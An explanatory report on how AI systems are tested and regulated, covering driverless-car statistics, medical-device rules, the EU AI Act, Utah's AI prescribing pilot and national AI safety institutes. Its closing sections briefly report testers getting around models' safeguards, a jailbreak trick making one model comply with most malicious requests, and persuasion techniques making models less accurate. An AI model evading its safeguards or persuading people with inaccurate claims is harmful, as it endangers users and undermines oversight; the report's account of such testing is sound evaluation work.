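A staged rollout puts the system into real use, but with only a few people at first. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, begins in a new city with a specialist on board. It then removes the specialist and carries only employees, then members of the public who have signed up, and finally anyone. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people rode during the sign-up stage, from February to August 2026. Waymo opened the service to everyone before it offered rides on freeways, which it tests separately.

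Such a rollout can reveal how passengers, other drivers and local roads affect the system. It usually finds common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. In the cities where Waymo has published comparisons, human drivers have about one crash that causes serious injury or death per million five-mile rides. At that rate, even human drivers would probably have had no such crash if they had given each of the 150,000 people in Dallas one five-mile ride. Early users may also differ from later ones, and the Dallas stage missed most of the winter.

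A randomised trial shows whether the system improves results, because chance decides who uses it. In the last stage of the immunotherapy study, 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. The median time per note was 4.0 minutes with the system and 7.1 minutes without it. The odds of getting a note completely right were 1.45 times as high with the system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 2.08, so the true gain could be negligible.

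Reviewers who used the system also agreed with each other much more about how severe a current side effect was. Their agreement scores rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their accuracy on severity did not clearly improve. Of the 14 people whose accuracy changed, eight did better and six did worse. Reviewers may have agreed more without becoming clearly more accurate because they all saw the same suggestions and sometimes accepted the same mistakes.

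*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a 2024 review of 86 trials by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 81% had a positive main result. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials, so the share among all trials could be lower. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive, which limits how many hospitals and conditions they can cover. A system that helped in one trial can still fail when a hospital changes its scanner.

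### How many tests are enough?

Any of these tests can end without a single failure, which does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n

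The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place at night, the upper limit on the night-time failure rate is 3/30, or 10%. In a city where 40% of use is at night, the overall failure rate could be about 4%, forty times the limit that the failure-free test seemed to support.

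Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Other claims need even more driving. The times in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

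| Type of failure | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', if the fleet has no failures | To measure the fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it is as safe as human drivers | To show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
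| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Measuring the fleet's own failure rate takes so many miles because estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 failures, whatever type of failure is being measured. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test-driving alone. They called for simulation, pilot projects and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

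Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the first figure, though mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Chance cannot explain a difference this large. Detecting it takes far fewer miles than the table's last column requires, because the improvement is about 95% rather than 20% and serious injuries are more common than deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, so these figures do not show whether fatal crashes are also less frequent.

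The data are Waymo's own, but outsiders can download them and repeat the analysis. The advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections were 96% below the human figure, while those in which one vehicle hit another from behind were 48% below it. None of the cities gets much snow, and the human figures exclude freeways. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, had pointed out that such a comparison requires the same range and frequency of conditions for both groups. Similarly, miles driven by an old version of the software are evidence about a new one only if the changes do not affect safety.

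Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence that was already justified. Suppose a car has either 0.1 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, engineers whose earlier tests made them 90% sure of the lower rate can be 98% sure, but engineers whose earlier tests made them 50% sure can be only 87% sure.

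### Safety standards and unknown limits

Many industries set safety levels that roughly correspond to tolerable failure rates. In aviation, these levels range from one failure in a thousand hours for minor functions to one in a billion for the most critical. Lohn argued in 2020 that AI does not fit this scheme, for two reasons.

The first is that AI failed too often even on familiar data. The best image classifiers of the time got more than 1% of ImageNet pictures wrong. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even the lowest aviation level. This comparison is somewhat harsh because a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images and one mistake may not cause an accident. But the mistakes are not independent, so a pedestrian in unusual clothing may confuse the system in every image.

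The second, more fundamental reason is that an AI system works out its response during use, when it is too late to test that response. The designer of ordinary braking software, by contrast, decides in advance how the car will respond to each sensor reading, and reviewers can check those decisions. Testers can measure an AI system's failure rate if they know which situations will occur, but AI is attractive precisely for situations that designers cannot fully list.

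Lohn proposed a new kind of safety level that sets an acceptable failure rate for each degree of unfamiliarity, from in-distribution to "very far" out-of-distribution. Certifiers would also have to estimate how often each degree occurs. An invented example shows why that estimate matters:

| Type of input | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
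| Somewhat unfamiliar | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 100 |

Very unfamiliar inputs make up an estimated 0.1% of all inputs but cause 84% of the failures. If their true share is 1%, the system fails about a thousand times per million inputs, and no test on familiar data would reveal that the estimate was wrong.

One option is to limit the system while it runs. A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs and make a car, for example, slow down, stop or rely more on radar than on its camera. Lohn accepts that this helps where a safe alternative exists, but points out that detecting an unfamiliar input does not show how the system will perform on it. The detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs, so it needs testing too.

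Another reply is to let a person take over. The car-safety grades already account for this by giving a common, life-threatening failure a B if a driver can easily control it and a D if nobody can. Lohn objects that this fallback disappears as automation increases. A sleeping passenger cannot take control of a car without a steering wheel, and some cyber-defence systems act too fast for anyone to intervene.

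Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses one to justify putting its cars on public roads without a human driver. A safety case can combine simulation results, track tests, limits on where the car drives and plans for handling failures, and it does not need a single measured failure rate for every condition. It cannot reveal an unknown frequency, but developers can state the figure they assumed, so that a reviewer who doubts the 0.1% in the example can work out what happens if it is 1%.

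## What do regulators require before high-stakes use?

A regulator can require particular tests, ask developers to argue from their own evidence that a system is safe, or wait for reports of what goes wrong. American rules for medical devices, the European Union's AI Act and the rules for driverless vehicles combine these approaches differently. None of them sets a general limit on how far performance may fall when conditions change.

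### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much of the AI that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, and makers need its permission to sell one. Most use a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that the new device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest need full premarket approval. Many 510(k) applications contain no new clinical study, so a device can reach hospitals after a test on stored images. Some software that advises clinicians escapes review. For example, hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model without FDA review.

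In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medicine. Under these principles, data should represent the intended patients, test data should be independent of training data, and makers should test devices under clinically relevant conditions. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers to explain how well their data match the patients and equipment the device will be used with, to use data from several sites, and to report results by subgroup. FDA guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it risks questions and delay.

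The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can be demanding when a device is new. IDx-DR was the first system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, its maker ran a prospective study of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. A prospective study defines its question before collecting data, so it includes the blurred photographs and unusual cases that a curated collection leaves out.

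Few medical AI devices have had a prospective study, which collects new data. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the public summaries of 130 devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use existing data. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, and 93 of the 130 had no reported test at more than one site. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 903 devices. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that 218 had none. Only 41 of the 505 had a prospective study.

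These figures probably understate the testing, because the public summaries are short and the FDA sees more than it publishes. But hospitals can see only the summaries. If a summary doesn't show whether a device works on patients like its own, a hospital must ask the maker or run its own silent trial.

### Updating an approved model

A maker that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply again. This discourages updates, including those that would fix a problem with a new scanner. Since 2022, American law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical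 Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that the maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application.

Suppose a company has a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays, and it expects hospitals to buy a new type of X-ray machine. Its plan could commit it to retraining the model on 5,000 images from the new machine, testing it on 2,000 others from at least three hospitals, and releasing the new version only if sensitivity is at least 90% on both the old machines and the new one. If the retrained model reaches 93% on the new machine but 86% on the old ones, the company cannot release it under the plan.

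Each new version needs its own test because of underspecification, but more attempts make it more likely that a substandard version will pass by luck. If a version slightly below the standard has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tests ten such versions, each on fresh data, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one passes.

A change control plan covers only changes the maker foresaw. It permits updates to a model but does not require anyone to check whether they are needed. If the patients change and the maker does not notice, the plan goes unused.

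On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to evaluate AI-enabled medical devices in real-world use (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency wrote that many makers rely mainly on retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, and that these are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. It asked what makers measure after release, what prompts them to look more closely and what they do when performance declines. It used "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, although different types of shift need different remedies.

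The FDA's request for public comment on how to measure and manage device performance closed on December 1, 2025. The FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no new duty. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes it as part of the agency's longer shift towards overseeing a device throughout its life.

Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as some malfunctions. This works for a pump that stops, but much less well for a model whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, because missed cases often go unnoticed.

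### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a single law that covers many fields. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the text with this year's amendments marked. The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether people qualify for loans. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do.

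Article 10 of the EU AI Act deals with distribution shift most directly. Training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. A company that trained a recruitment system on French applicants and sells it in Poland therefore has to consider how Polish applicants differ. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a company has met the requirement about settings if it trained and tested the system on data from the intended setting.

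Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings, and the instructions must state how accurate it is. If the system keeps learning after its release, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. This would apply to a lending system whose forecasts help cause the defaults it later trains on.

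The Act does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and their slow progress was a main reason for postponing the duties. Without standards, two developers could measure robustness in different ways, one with artificial noise and the other with data from another country, and both could reasonably argue that they comply.

Organisations that use a system also have duties under Article 26. An employer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is sensible because the employer will probably be the first to know when it starts hiring for a different kind of job. But few employers can tell whether their applicants resemble the people in the training data, because they have never seen that data.

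For most uses in Annex III, the developer checks its own compliance before release. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits need an outside assessment, and AI in regulated products generally goes through the outside check the product already needs. A substantial change requires a new assessment. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the developer specified the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. This exception closely resembles the FDA's change control plans.

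Article 60 lets developers test Annex III systems in real conditions before the systems meet all the other requirements. Developers must send a plan to the national authority, which in many cases has 30 days to object, and must usually get participants' informed consent. They must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

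Such a test can find problems that tests on stored data would miss, but two of its safeguards, consent and the time limit, restrict what it can show. People who agree to take part may differ from those who later have no choice. If applicants are half younger and half older, and 80% of the younger ones but only 40% of the older ones consent, older people will make up only a third of the test group. A six-month test also misses half of the year, which could matter for a system that assesses applicants for seasonal work. Reweighting the results can correct for the age mix, but it can't replace data from the missing months.

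As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It came into force on July 27, days before most of the duties would have started, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission may limit the Act where a sector's own law already has similar requirements, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains.

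Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. This test is poorly suited to distribution shift, because a recruitment system that its developer never alters can stay outside the Act for years even if the applicants it assesses change completely. A developer that redesigns its system to handle the new applicants may bring it under the Act.

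### Automated vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, much of which comes from a United Nations forum in Geneva. On June 24, 2026, that forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules are meant to give governments common safety requirements and a shared way to check them.

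The rules exist in two versions. One is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The other is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which must write it into their own law before it is binding. The first version was not yet in force in early December 2026, because member countries have six months to object after the UN formally notifies them.

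Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the template requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, write a safety case from the results, and monitor and report on its vehicles after release.

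Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft sets no single performance threshold. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and reports from vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

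There is a good argument for requiring a safety case instead of one standard test. If every car had to brake for a dummy that steps out from behind a parked van at noon, the results would be easy to compare. But manufacturers could prepare for the test, and a pass would be weak evidence that the car would brake for a cyclist at dusk. A safety case can provide evidence for each part of the operating domain, and a company that wants to extend the domain to snow has to show that its cars can drive safely in snow.

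The drawback is that the manufacturer selects the evidence, and two authorities may judge the same argument differently. Much of the evidence will also come from simulators, which may not match real roads. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs therefore includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible and examples of the events that manufacturers must report. These reports are essential because test driving alone cannot prove safety before release, as Kalra and Paddock concluded.

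Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Officials judge a vehicle for the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself, so a car could win approval for dry motorways but not for country lanes. The transport secretary must monitor how approved vehicles perform and publish the findings. The government has planned to bring the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

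American federal law has traditionally required no approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it loosened that order in 2025. Crash reports reveal individual failures, but they can't show a change in the failure rate without the number of miles driven in each set of conditions. If a company's crashes double after it starts driving at night, night driving may be more dangerous for its cars, or the company may be driving twice as much.

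States control where driverless cars can drive. Since 2018, California has required companies that want a permit for these cars to describe the operating domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. A company with permission for one operating domain in California can therefore face quite different requirements in another state.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system serves adults, excludes severe acne and chooses from preapproved topical treatments. These limits make a catastrophic mistake unlikely, whoever the patients are.

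The legal basis for the Utah pilot is an agreement that relaxes particular state rules for a limited time. Both the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that licenses the profession must sign it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's 2026 agreement with Nolla states that the state does not endorse the technology, makes the company responsible for monitoring, and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Federal law still applies, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

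Physician oversight decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From the 101st to the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample. Sources differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), citing the company, describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and of 10% of prescriptions each month in the third. The company says two physicians check each prescription in the first stage. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

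These patient numbers are small for such targets. If the system's true rate of agreement were only 90%, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on the first 100 patients. After 500 patients without a serious adverse event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such events would still be about 0.6% (3/500).

To see what the design would detect if the patients changed, suppose physicians disagree with 3% of the system's prescriptions for patients under 45 and 30% of those for older patients, whose rashes are more often rosacea, which can look like acne. These figures are invented. If 5% of the early patients are over 45, physicians disagree with 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.4% of prescriptions, and the system will probably pass. If an advertisement then raises the share of older patients to 30%, disagreement rises to 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 30% = 11.1%.

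If this happened in either of the first two stages, the physicians would probably notice, since they see every case. In the first stage, they could also stop a wrong prescription before it reached the patient. In the last stage, detection depends on how many prescriptions the system writes. The table assumes that physicians check 10% of them each month and keep applying the 95% target.

| Prescriptions checked in a month | Chance that the sample still meets the target after the change | Chance that the sample misses the target if nothing has changed |
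|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 22% |
| 50 | 7% | 37% |
| 100 | 3% | 27% |

The physicians would almost certainly see the change within two months at 1,000 prescriptions a month, but could easily miss it for a month or more at 200. In the last column, the system was so close to the limit from the beginning that a bad month would often be due to chance, and the physicians might learn to ignore it.

The full review in the middle stage could reveal the weakness before the mix of patients changes, if Utah broke down the results by age. About 20 of its 400 patients would be over 45, and physicians would disagree with about six of their prescriptions, compared with about 11 of the other 380. In Utah's earlier pilot, where an AI renews existing prescriptions, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may work alone in that class, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot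 Will See You Now*. Utah could apply a similar rule to age groups or skin tones.

Some failures would go undetected however many prescriptions were sampled. A sample of prescriptions leaves out patients whom the system wrongly turned away, unless it passed their cases to a physician. The physicians may also rely on the same photographs and questionnaire as the system, in which case both can miss a condition that a doctor would recognise in person. Agreement between them would then stay high even though patients got the wrong treatment. Physician review of every reported side effect is a partial check, but an ineffective cream may never prompt a report.

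The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so full review could end as early as late December. Physicians would then be checking only a sample during the first summer, which matters because some acne creams make skin more sensitive to sunlight.

Utah is drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a November 24 draft bill that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Only the first 100 acne patients receive meaningful review under that definition.

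## What do national AI safety institutes test?

AI safety institutes usually test general-purpose models used in many products, whereas a medical regulator judges one product for a stated use. The institutes mostly try to find out whether a model could help somebody cause severe harm. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments soon set up their own.

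| Body | Founded | Where it belongs | Must developers let it test their models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Science and technology department | No |
| CAISSI (United States) | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | NIST, the standards agency | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | A government IT agency | No |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 |
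| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | No |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | A government research institute | No, but developers of the largest models must report to a ministry |
| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | A network of existing state bodies | No |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI. It employs its own researchers, designs its own tests and has released Inspect, the software it uses to run them, for anyone to use. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers also study whether people could lose control of AI systems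 and how chatbots influence their users.

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have voluntarily let it test theirs, often before release. Developers benefit because the institute can draw on government knowledge of weapons, and its testers find weaknesses that a company can still fix. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave British and American testers several versions of a safeguard and redesigned parts of it after the testers found ways around it. But a developer can refuse, or give the testers only a few days.

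What testers can learn depends as much on the kind of access they have as on the time they get. With ordinary access, testers send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. For some tests, developers supply a version that refuses fewer requests, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses every question about them. Testers rarely see the training data. The institute does not certify models as safe, and the developer decides whether to release them.

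### The American centre's three names

The US AI Safety Institute began work under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public information about the tests or cover all the leading developers.

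President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main government contact for testing. Lutnick wanted people to be able to find out there whether somebody had checked a model, but said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

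The centre got its third name after Trump decided in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). By October 12 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its published task list repeats much of the 2025 wording with "SI" in place of "AI", so this renaming seems to have changed its work very little.

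NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents the United States against foreign rules that it considers burdensome. Assessing capabilities could include some general tests, but the list does not mention how reliably a system serves ordinary users.

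ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

It is also unclear where the centre's leaders will work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce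 Department. The Associated Press then reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Neither report establishes that the three have formally changed jobs. Some critics fear that the White House or the industry could influence the centre's findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

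The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The centre still issues guidance on methods. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. A bill that would establish the centre in law cleared the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

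### The White House framework

Trump created a separate, mostly secret American testing process on June 2, 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told several agencies to build classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or support cyberattacks, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold, and NIST only advises.

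Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an official said in August that the framework for this process was final. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In early September a coalition from the left and right called on the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) added that the administration had largely left open-source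 developers out of the preview. On September 10, CBS News (2026) found that the White House had still not released the framework. The administration's later announcements concern a separate voluntary accord with six companies, so outsiders still have little basis for judging the tests.

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the voluntary review process could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers may feel less free to refuse to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests.

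These tests are unlikely to reveal much about distribution shift in ordinary products. For example, a model could give wrong medical advice to every speaker of a dialect that is rare in its training data and still be far below a threshold for cyberattack capability.

### Asia, France and the European Union

Japan's institute recommends that companies test more broadly. Its 2024 evaluation guide lists ten aspects of AI safety, including robustness, fairness and data quality as well as security. The guide is advice for developers and users and contains no results for particular products.

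Singapore has gone further towards testing products in use. In 2025 its media and technology regulator and an associated foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing companies. The testers examined whole applications, including ones for hospitals and banks, not just the models. Singapore's institute itself focuses on research and has helped lead joint exercises with other countries.

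South Korea's institute is part of a state electronics laboratory. Since January 2026, South Korean law has required developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computation to manage the models' risks and report to the science ministry. France's INESIA coordinates four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a measurement laboratory that already tested industrial products.

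The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than the other bodies. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe harms that could spread widely. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself or through outside experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice that helps companies comply singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tests therefore cover largely the same subjects as in Britain, even though the EU requires developers to cooperate.

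### What the published evaluations measure

The table groups some published results by the question the testers were trying to answer. The British figures on hacking and safeguards come from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. Models have improved a lot since then.

| Type of test | Question | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
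| Dangerous capabilities | Could the model help with an attack? | In Britain's tests, models completed about half of beginner-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024 |
| Safeguards | Can a user get around the model's refusals? | British testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested |
| Model behaviour | What does the model tend to do? | In American tests in 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models |
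| Reliability in ordinary use | How well does the system serve ordinary users? | In a British experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet |

Most published work belongs in the first two rows. The British report covers hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society, but has no general measure of how often products give their users correct answers. The institutes keep many results private, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how they divide their effort, but their stated mandates suggest the same priorities as their publications.

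British testers needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This comparison is useful evidence about deliberate attacks, but it provides little information about natural shifts in data.

Some behaviour studies come closer to everyday use. In one, researchers including members of the British institute had nearly 77,000 people discuss politics with 19 language models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Because the study assigned the topics, it measured models' ability to change opinions more than what happens when people choose their own questions.

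The American evaluation of DeepSeek included several kinds of test. When evaluators used a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation also included standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Those scores might help a company choose a model, but they were averages on fixed benchmarks and did not show how the model would perform with that company's customers.

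A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities does not show that a model is reliable. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), which is alarming, but a hospital could not use a system that is right about only three in ten patients. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities also give a model good prompts, tools and plenty of time, because they want to measure its best performance. Ordinary users get something closer to its typical performance, on questions they may phrase badly.

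The main exception in the United States is ARIA, a NIST programme that tests systems with ordinary users and is separate from CAISI's national-security work.

### Who tests everyday performance?

Most of the responsibility for testing how AI systems handle real-world data falls to sector regulators and the organisations that use AI. The FDA reviews medical devices, vehicle authorities oversee cars, and national authorities will enforce most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Government users have similar duties for their own systems. The Congressional Research Service describes a June 2026 memorandum in which Trump told national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

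This division makes sense because few people can judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and some of the necessary information is secret. A hospital can test a pneumonia model on its own patients, but it can't reasonably be expected to test for weapons risks. A developer can also fix a chatbot's bad tax answers after users complain, but waiting for harm could be too dangerous when one successful attack with a new virus might kill millions.

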